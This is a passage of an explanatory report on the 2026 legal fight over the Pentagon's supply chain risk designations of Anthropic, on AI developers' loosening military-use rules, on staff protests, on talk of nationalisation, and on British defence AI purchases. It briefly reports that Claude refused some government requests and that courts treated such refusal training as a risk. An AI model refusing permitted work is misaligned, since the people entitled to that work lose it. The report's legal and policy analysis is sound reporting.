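| What must officials do first? | Find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | Make similar findings, and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond unless the need is urgent |
| Who hears a challenge? | A federal district court | The appeals court in Washington |

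A designation under section 3252 is a narrow tool that lets the defense secretary override the usual contracting process to protect the military's most sensitive systems, as Just Security, another legal publication, explains. Justice Department lawyers accepted these limits in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, they said contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other agencies. This designation did not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. Hegseth, however, had told the same contractors on X to end all business with Anthropic.

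### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, deciding the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say about public matters. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had not spoken.

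Lin found the motive in officials' own words. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon gave Anthropic a security clearance and praised its product. Government lawyers had also written that they feared hidden changes to the model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company.

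That last inference is open to doubt. On 24 February Hegseth demanded that Anthropic sign the Pentagon's terms. He did not ask it to retract anything or stop giving interviews, as he probably would have if he had mainly wanted to silence a critic. But the contract cannot explain the scale of the response. If the government had only wanted a more cooperative military supplier, it would not have needed to remove Claude from the agency that oversees housing finance, or to forbid defence contractors to deal with Anthropic at all.

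Lin also considered a more lenient test, which gives the government extra freedom to act on the speech of its employees and contractors. She held that the test did not apply, because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, and that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

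The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to give people notice and a hearing before it takes away a right. Anthropic got neither before it lost its good name and its right to compete for federal work. Lin relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker. The judges in that case held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai and let it respond before labelling it a Chinese military company, and Lin saw no reason to give an American supplier less protection.

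A hearing would also have been useful, because Anthropic could quickly have corrected Michael's belief that it was able to interfere with Claude during an operation. Lin found no urgency that could excuse not holding one, because the Pentagon decides when to install any new version of Claude.

Lin held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert hostile acts, not open arguments over contract terms. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking "probing questions" or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

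Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone had considered one, and he did not discuss any in his six letters to congressional committees. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over this task for AI in a reorganisation, but nobody had changed the regulation.

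Lin also called the designation arbitrary, because officials wrote their reasons after Hegseth had announced the result, then changed them in court. She found that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had acted unlawfully by issuing final orders to drop Anthropic. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

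Her ruling does not require anyone to use Claude. The Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier through ordinary contracting.

### The appeals court's ruling

On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to reconsider. It received the Pentagon's decision by early June and then filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first.

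Katsas wrote the appeals court's 25 September opinion, and Rao joined it. The case depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the phrase should be read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", so the law covers only hostile acts. Katsas read it neutrally, as to "arrange, operate, or control", according to the passages Anthropic quotes in its petition. National Law Review explains that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition, once for what a person does to a product and once for the effect on how the product works. The majority did not think the word always implies bad intent.

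On this reading, Anthropic's own description of its work was enough, because training Claude to decline certain tasks shapes its design to deny the user a function. RedState reports that Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk.

The majority also had to decide whether Hegseth had enough evidence for the designation. The evidence included that Anthropic trains Claude and could supply altered versions, and that Claude had refused some government requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had since resolved those refusals. The majority still found "ample support" for the designation. It did not need the abandoned claim that Anthropic can alter Claude after delivery, because the possibility that Anthropic could alter a future version was enough.

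Anthropic's remaining arguments also failed. The judges accepted that Hegseth had no reasonable alternative to immediate exclusion. They found no retaliation because they attributed his decision to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not to its public advocacy. They excused gaps in the procedure because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" his decision. That reasoning is probably the weakest part of the ruling, since Hegseth had announced on X that his decision was final, and an official who has already made up his mind can always say that a hearing would not have changed it.

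The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She would have limited the law to cases of deception or subversion. In May, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, although Congress had described the threats it wanted to address. The dictionary meaning is very broad. It could cover a company that sells the Pentagon secure phones designed to erase themselves after ten wrong passwords, because the company controls the design so as to deny a function. The majority can reply that a secretary must also find that excluding the product is necessary for national security, which nobody would believe of the phones. But that safeguard depends on judges being willing to question the finding, and in Anthropic's case they deferred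 to it.

The decision also gives other suppliers reason to worry. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a computer industry association, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. All the main frontier developers, including those whose models replaced Claude, train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition of a risk covers that training. An "any lawful use" clause might still protect these developers in practice, because the Pentagon would have less reason to complain.

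### How can both rulings stand?

The courts reviewed different orders under different laws. Anthropic can fall outside a law about adversaries and inside a law about "any person", and the appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, as ETV Bharat reports. For contractors the result is a split, which National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes in detail. (FASCSA is the 2018 act.)

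| Who wants to use Claude, and for what? | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| Pentagon staff, on Pentagon systems | The Pentagon may exclude it |
| Contractors, for Pentagon work | The Pentagon may forbid it |
| Contractors, for other customers | Allowed |
| Civilian agencies | Allowed, because Lin blocked Trump's order, but no agency has to use it |

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute. Lin found that he was punishing speech and owed Anthropic a hearing, while the appeals court found that speech was not the cause and that a hearing would have made no difference. Lin was also judging Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings, which look far more like punishment than a designation does. That explains only part of the disagreement, because she found the designation retaliatory too.

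Neither court has to follow the other, so the conflicting findings can both remain in force. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the appeals court for the western states, which paused the case to wait for the ruling in Washington. A further appeal in California or a Supreme Court decision could settle the conflict.

### The rehearing request

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. Full-court rehearings are rare, and the company has to show that the case is exceptionally important or that the ruling conflicts with earlier ones. It claims both. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth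 bypassed the notice the statute requires, that the ruling contradicts the court's own decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored clear evidence of retaliation.

The due process argument may be the easiest for the full court to accept. The same court had ruled for Hesai on a similar point five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. To reject the argument, it would have to explain why an American company deserved less warning than a Chinese one. The government could answer that section 4713 expressly allows officials to act before giving warning when the need is urgent, and that the country was at war.

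Fifteen outside briefs backed Anthropic before the September ruling, including ones from 149 former judges and from employees of OpenAI and Google, while only one, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, backed the government. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who urged a rehearing on 20 October, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

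*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November because it sees no broad legal question in the case. That position is hard to defend, since section 4713 covers technology bought by agencies across the government and the majority's definition does not depend on anything specific to Anthropic.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The prediction is plausible, but three cases are weak evidence without a count of the requests for full-court review that the court turned down. The request in Anthropic's case was still pending on 20 November, and no decision appears to have followed by early December.

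### What did the break cost?

Anthropic's direct loss was small, because the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million under their 2025 agreement. But the company told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

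These estimates come from Anthropic and assume that the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors both stayed in force, but Lin blocked both within a month. The government argued that Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation since then showed it had suffered no real harm. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came while her injunction protected the company. The actual loss is therefore probably far below the estimates. The Pentagon part of the loss has continued throughout, since no court has suspended the section 4713 designation.

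Contractors had to find out where they were using Claude, which was difficult because a company may buy software that calls the model in the background, or may have used Claude to write code now in its own product. Trade associations told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and of members that had to re-engineer what they sell to the government. Since September, contractors have also had to expect more requests to certify that their Pentagon work is free of Anthropic's products, and a wrong answer could put them in breach of contract.

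The Pentagon spent more than half a year moving its classified work from Claude to other models, much of it during a war. It narrowly missed its own 180-day deadline of 1 September, and by Michael's count about a tenth of the work had still not moved on 10 September. Most of the replacement suppliers signed their agreements for classified networks only in May, which left about four months for most of the move. Besides the usual testing and approval, staff would have had to rework the instructions they had written for Claude and check that the new models' answers were as good.

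The Pentagon has not published what it lost by excluding Claude. It now has several suppliers on its classified networks, but it could have added them without removing Claude. Its losses are the work of switching to other models and whatever Claude would still do better than they do. No public test compares Claude with its replacements on military work.

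## How has defence work changed the developers?

Most of the leading developers once had written rules against military work, and have since relaxed most of those rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their first changes between January 2024 and February 2025, before the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements with three of the four. Those agreements therefore cannot have influenced the first changes, though the hope of military business may have. After the agreements, developers made further concessions, mostly because the Pentagon asked for them. Direct military income is too small to explain much of the change in policy. Developers had more reason to worry about what else the government could do to their business, and about rivals that would accept the terms they refused.

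### How the written rules changed

Google had the first public fight over military AI. In 2018 it was helping Project Maven analyse drone footage, under a contract worth a few million dollars. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work (The Next Web, *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*), and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published AI principles.

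In those principles Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". But it said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen noted in Bloomberg that this left Google's cloud business free to seek lucrative government deals. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, the company won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

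In February 2025, Google deleted the passage on weapons and surveillance from its 2018 pledge, which had limited what the company itself would build, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Its April 2026 agreement for classified networks instead advises the customer that Google's AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

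OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, according to The Intercept. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. In December 2024 it announced that it would work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems that detect and stop hostile drones. Such systems are arguably weapons, though they target machines rather than people. The agreements of June 2025 and February 2026 followed.

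Anthropic kept its general policy but made exceptions for government customers. In June 2024 it began to let selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but still prohibited domestic surveillance, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. By January 2026 its rules for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations, and in the talks over GenAI.mil it had offered to drop all but two of its restrictions. Anthropic was among the first developers to work with the Pentagon, whose terms it later refused. In a February 2026 statement, it said it had supported the military since June 2024 and was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks.

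Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models. Meta prohibited military use of them until November 2024, when it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military were using an older Llama model. Meta's ban had restrained only people who chose to obey it, so keeping it in full would have held back American users more than Chinese ones.

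xAI does not appear to have had a general ban on military work to give up. It accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems in February 2026.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018: no weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | 2026: customers "should not" use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without appropriate oversight |
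| OpenAI | Until January 2024: no "military and warfare" uses | 2026: no directing of autonomous weapons, no mass domestic surveillance, no high-stakes automated decisions |
| Anthropic | June 2024, for government users: no design or use of weapons, no domestic surveillance | 2026: no lethal autonomous warfare, no mass surveillance of Americans |
| Meta | Until November 2024: no military use | Open to US national security agencies and contractors |
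| xAI | No general ban known | 2026: reportedly any lawful use |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed their rules on weapons and surveillance in the same way. "Weapons" became "autonomous weapons", and "surveillance" became "mass surveillance", usually of Americans. The newer rules allow AI to help an officer choose targets for an ordinary missile, which was clearly against the spirit of the older ones.

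### Did the contracts come first?

OpenAI dropped its ban 17 months before its Pentagon agreement began, Anthropic made its first exceptions 13 months before its own, and Google deleted its pledge five months before. Meta received none of the four awards. The 2025 agreements therefore can't have caused the first changes, but the developers may still have changed their rules to win contracts, since a company normally has to change its rules before it can bid for work those rules forbid.

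Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave many engineers an example of a democracy defending itself with commercial technology. It may well have changed opinions, but OpenAI's ban lasted nearly two more years and Google's pledge almost three, so the war does not explain when the companies changed their policies.

Google cited competition with China as its reason. That is a fair argument for helping a democratic country's armed forces, but it does not explain why Google also had to delete its promise not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms, since it could have competed while keeping that promise.

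OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made their first moves under Biden, so the change of government in January 2025 cannot explain them. It may have influenced Google, which deleted its pledge about two weeks after Trump's inauguration. It certainly affected what followed, because Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" clauses.

Improvements in the models best explain why developers changed their policies on military use in 2024. While armed forces had little use for a language model, a ban on "military and warfare" lost OpenAI almost no business. By early 2024 Central Command was running one on a classified network, and the bans began to exclude customers who wanted the product. The improvements explain the timing of the changes, but not how sincere each company was about its reasons, since a more useful model is also easier to sell.

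The later changes can be traced more clearly to pressure from the Pentagon. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions in the autumn of 2025, a few months after its award. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this as a response to the Pentagon's demand that the company remove all of them, and mentions no new test of the model to justify the concessions. OpenAI and Google also accepted broad terms for classified work after becoming suppliers, when the Pentagon was insisting on such terms from everyone.

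### How much does the money matter?

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the company's October 2026 IPO prospectus. Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* estimates that OpenAI earns about $2 billion a month. The $2 million that the Pentagon first committed to OpenAI equals about 45 minutes of revenue at that rate. The full $200 million, spread over two years, would be about 0.4% of its revenue for that period.

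These sums may grow, and the 1% leaves out whatever Anthropic earns from contractors that use Claude in their own government work. But developers have much more to lose outside defence. When Hegseth tried to forbid defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic, the company feared losing billions of dollars, mostly from private customers. In March Anthropic publicly assured its customers that the designation covered only their direct work on Pentagon contracts. In June the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone.

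Anthropic's prospectus describes this exposure in detail, and 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company warns that the fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections. It also warns that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Other risks in the filing include selective enforcement of rules, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

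Lawyers write such lists partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned, so listing a risk doesn't mean the company expects it to happen. But the government had already done some of these things to Anthropic. Mint compares the filing with that of SpaceX, which warned that worse relations with government agencies could lose it government business. Anthropic's warning is broader because it also covers the possibility that official hostility could spread to customers with no ties to the government.

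The filing also gives shareholders a reason to treat the company's public statements on safety as a financial cost. Anthropic's investors already disagreed about the Pentagon dispute in March, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Anthropic will probably hear more such disagreement from public shareholders, although its voting structure gives most of them little power to act on it.

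### Rivals, secrecy and staff from the Pentagon

A developer that refuses military work loses more when its competitors accept that work. When Google left Project Maven in 2018, Palantir took over, so Google gave up the contract, and probably some influence over how the military used the technology, without stopping the project. In 2026, Google could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had become a "supply chain risk" by refusing. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports both arguments. Google also stands to profit from Anthropic, in which it is investing up to $40 billion.

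The next developer to refuse the Pentagon's terms will have even less bargaining power than Anthropic had. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on classified networks until early 2026, yet it could not persuade the Pentagon to accept two restrictions. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported. With several suppliers, it can replace one of them much faster.

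Competition for staff can give developers a reason to refuse government demands. Semafor reported that Anthropic's conflicts with the White House have mostly improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire. Developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, so this benefit may be worth more than a government contract that brings in very little revenue. The benefit also makes Anthropic's refusal slightly weaker evidence that the company acted on principle.

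Making a separate version of a model for the military reduces conflict inside a company. With a product like Claude Gov, a developer can loosen the rules for one customer without loosening them for the public. It can also train and test that version for military work, although the jobs of the people who do this then depend on the military customer. Google supplied its general-purpose models instead. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told Nolan that this carried "huge risks" because nobody had trained or evaluated those models specifically for military uses. Supplying the general-purpose models also means that everyone who improves Gemini is working on a military product, whether they agreed to or not.

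Secrecy makes it harder for staff to object. People without a security clearance cannot find out how the military uses a model on classified networks, and colleagues with a clearance cannot tell them. But companies sometimes keep more from their staff than the law requires. According to the same researcher, many at Google did not know about the April agreement. Management circulated a memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships without acknowledging the agreement, although the company had confirmed it to the press.

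Some people who shape developers' military policy used to work for the Pentagon. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, spent more than 15 years in defence policy, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, Broadband Breakfast reports. Technology executives have also taken part-time military roles. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels to advise it, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer.

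These ties are more likely a result of the first policy changes than a cause. OpenAI would have had little need for someone in Zier's role while it banned military use, and Weil and Bosworth joined the reserves after their companies had opened up to military work. The ties could still make the changes harder to reverse, since a company with military customers, cleared staff and executives in the reserves has many people who would argue against ending that work. But a former official knows surveillance law and Pentagon procedure, and may spot an empty contract phrase that an engineer would miss. Neither Zier's advice nor what OpenAI did with it is public, so outsiders can't judge her influence.

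### What did staff resistance achieve?

The 2018 protest achieved the most. It ended Google's part in Maven and led the company to make a pledge that lasted more than six years. The Pentagon continued Maven, which later became the targeting system used in Iran.

The 2026 protest at Google was smaller than the one in 2018 and came too late. On 27 April, more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that Google could not see what the military did with its AI on classified networks, so promises about its use meant little. Google confirmed the deal the next day. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement and called its terms "shameful".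 Nothing suggests that Google changed them. The company said in a statement that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

A former Google employee who resigned over Maven gave Nolan several reasons why staff have lost influence. Layoffs have made people more cautious, and companies hope that AI will replace some engineers. After 2018 Google also shut down its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that employees had used to organise. The 2018 contract was also small enough for Google to drop and lose almost nothing, whereas by 2026 the company was serving the entire Pentagon workforce and had seen what happened to Anthropic.

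An internal process at Google was more effective. On 11 February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that turns spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. It had already advanced in the contest. Google publicly cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The withdrawal came more than two months before the open letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Google's reviewers apparently still had some power over an obvious weapons project, but the company was willing to supply a general model that customers could use for many things, including weapons.

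At OpenAI, the February agreement led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The wording on bought data followed on 2 March, within days of the original announcement. That change is the clearest gain from any of the 2026 protests, but employees share the credit with customers and outside critics, who complained at the same time.

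On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, a competitor, "in their personal capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The appeals court there still upheld the designation. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Judge Lin cited them when she found that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government had not disputed that point, so their brief strengthened an argument that Anthropic was already winning.

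### Capture or a change of mind?

A company is "captured" when its judgments come to follow the interests of a powerful customer and it would not have reached them independently. Sincere revision means that it changed its mind because the facts or the arguments changed. Both can produce exactly the same new policy, so the policy alone cannot tell them apart. Other evidence can:

| Evidence | What capture would predict | What sincere revision would predict |
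|---|---|---|
| Timing of the reasons | They appear after the customer's demand | The company records them earlier, with tests or arguments |
| Profitable work | The company accepts whatever the customer wants | It turns some work down |
| Direction of change | Rules only loosen | Rules also tighten when evidence of harm appears |
| Other customers | Rules loosen only for the most powerful one | The same reasoning applies to similar customers |

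Google's record is mixed. Before the 2025 award, it deleted its pledge and gave a reason that explains only part of the deletion. It later turned down the drone contest, which a company wholly under the Pentagon's influence would not have done, but it hid its ethical reason for doing so, perhaps to avoid offending the Pentagon.

OpenAI tightened its contract in March 2026, which is evidence against complete capture, although public anger seems to have influenced that decision more than any new fact about its models. OpenAI also supports laws on the "highest-risk" military uses of AI. This would be good evidence of independence if the company named uses the Pentagon wants and lobbied to ban them. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed which uses OpenAI means as an unanswered question.

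Anthropic's refusal in February is the best evidence of independence that any developer has given, because the company knew it would lose its Pentagon business and perhaps much more. Its earlier concessions are harder to interpret. The usage policy is meant to restrict applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", so the list of restrictions should shrink as the models improve. If Anthropic tested Claude on each newly permitted use before dropping the restriction, that would suggest it revised the policy sincerely, whereas dropping restrictions to save the contract and finding reasons later would look more like capture, or at least like ordinary bargaining. The company's internal records from September 2025 would probably show which happened, but they are not public.

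Those records would be useful for every developer, especially any records of managers overruling safety staff who advised against a change. Without such records, the first relaxations look mostly like decisions by companies whose products had just become useful to a new type of customer. The later ones look like concessions to a buyer with unusual power over the rest of the companies' business.

### Who should set the limits?

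In 2018 Google published principles that it called "concrete standards" to govern its research and business decisions. Google assumed that a company would decide what its AI could do in a war. By July 2026 OpenAI saw a smaller role for companies. It wrote in its national security principles, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that developers should advise on government decisions about AI but should not be the only ones making them.

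OpenAI has also asked for more supervision of itself. In March 2025 it wanted relief from state AI laws, but in July 2026 it backed federal testing of advanced models. That October it told California's governor that it supported mandatory "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. The Hindustan Times editorial presents this as a turn away from a hands-off attitude and suggests the motives may be commercial, such as burdening smaller competitors with rules. But OpenAI's position has shifted more than once. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models.

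Google never announced a similar change of view, but its agreement implies one. Turner wrote that the company "affirms it can't veto usage". Anthropic wants Congress to set limits too, but insists on its own restrictions until Congress does.

### From independence to possible state ownership

Company leaders began to talk openly about nationalisation during the Anthropic dispute. In an online question session soon after OpenAI's deal, Altman said he had long thought it "might be better" if building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) "were a government project". He said this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, but called a close partnership between governments and developers "super important". In the same session, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company's contracts would not oblige it to hand such a system to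 the Pentagon, because "we control which models we deploy", as SoylentNews recorded. Since Altman said his view was an old one, the dispute may have changed how openly he discussed it more than what he believed.

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military, the result would be nationalisation. Elon Musk replied, "Good point," according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Palantir earns much of its money from the military, so Karp had an interest in developers cooperating with it. But his argument doesn't depend on that interest, because an industry that hurts many voters and also refuses to help the state has few allies when politicians want to take control of it.

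On 5 June Trump said that the US government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out of the plan. In July, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that US sovereign funds hold a 5% stake in each leading developer.

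A 5% stake would normally bring income and little control, but the Hindustan Times editorial warns that governments rarely settle for that. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the Trump administration demanded a veto over some company decisions, then used it to keep an Illinois plant open. The editorial also suggests that OpenAI might gain benefits such as cheaper borrowing for data centres, faster permits, and a government reluctant to let the company fail. If the editorial is right, these benefits would give a developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing more reason to please the state than any Pentagon contract does.

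Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) thinks the filing may leave out the more specific danger that the government could take control of the company cheaply. Both accounts can be true if the filing discusses nationalisation only in general terms.

Porcaro starts with a simple company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. The Constitution lets the government seize private property if it pays "just compensation", so taking the whole company would cost about $200 million. Taking 51% would cost $102 million and give the government the same control. Anthropic's structure separates control from money. A trust holds one special share, which appoints most of the board. The founders' company holds another, which carries 50.1% of the vote on other matters. Neither share has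 any claim on profits. A government that seized just these two shares would control Anthropic, and a court might set compensation for them well below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to sell its shares.

Porcaro considers such a takeover of Anthropic unlikely in the near future, and the legal obstacles are serious. A president might need approval from Congress, which the Supreme Court required in 1952 when Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills. Shareholders would sue, and judges might reject such a novel way of taking a company. Anthropic's engineers could also resign, since no court can order them to keep working. If they did, the government would own the existing models but might be unable to build the next ones.

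## How do other governments deal with AI developers?

Outside the United States and China, armed forces that want the best models must generally buy them from companies subject to American law. Britain mostly accepts this dependence, but it has built a state laboratory to test the models. France has an agreement with a French developer, and Germany has encouraged its own makers of military AI. Israel relied on Microsoft until the company cut off some services to an intelligence unit. China has capable developers of its own and far more power over them. Any armed force can also download a model whose weights are public, whether or not the developer approves.

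### Britain's memoranda and purchases

In 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made agreements with three developers. Its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), from February, is mainly about helping people find government information and services online and does not mention defence. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), from July, includes "defence and security" among the areas where the two sides may work together. The December agreement with Google DeepMind, a London-based company owned by Google, is the most detailed. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company will give government testers priority access to its frontier models and may offer departments a version of Gemini.

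None of the three is legally binding. They contain no promise to buy anything and no rules on military use, which makes them very different from the Pentagon's agreements with the same companies. A British minister could not use them to make a developer hand over a model, nor could a developer use them to object to what British forces did with one.

The UK Ministry of Defence started with a £200,000 contract for experiments with language models, which ran from May 2024 to July 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site. One experiment involved a tool for searching the ministry's own policies and regulations. In September 2025 the ministry hired Google Cloud for £400 million to build a "sovereign" cloud, with extra controls over where data goes and who can access it (Google Cloud, 2025).

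The British Ministry of Defence's largest known commitment to AI-related software is to Palantir. The ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) covers three years from April 2026 and is worth £240.6 million. The software supports "live operational decision making" at several levels of secrecy and connects with allies' Palantir systems. The ministry awarded the contract without a competition. The contract notice does not name any frontier model, but American forces got Claude through Palantir's software, and British forces could get a model in the same way. The ministry will check every three months that the platform is available, that Palantir fixes problems on time and that the software meets individual programmes' requirements. These checks would not reveal that a model was giving wrong answers unless a programme's requirements included accuracy.

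The public record of this spending is also incomplete. The ministry published Palantir contracts worth $128 million over ten years but paid the company $375 million, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in Fakti.bg's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts*. Part of the gap comes from at least one contract whose details the ministry withheld for national security reasons.

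Britain has a targeting programme called Asgard. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies, including Anduril, Oracle and the German company Helsing, that will develop decision-support software for it over four years. Official policy, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

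### What the AI Security Institute gives Britain

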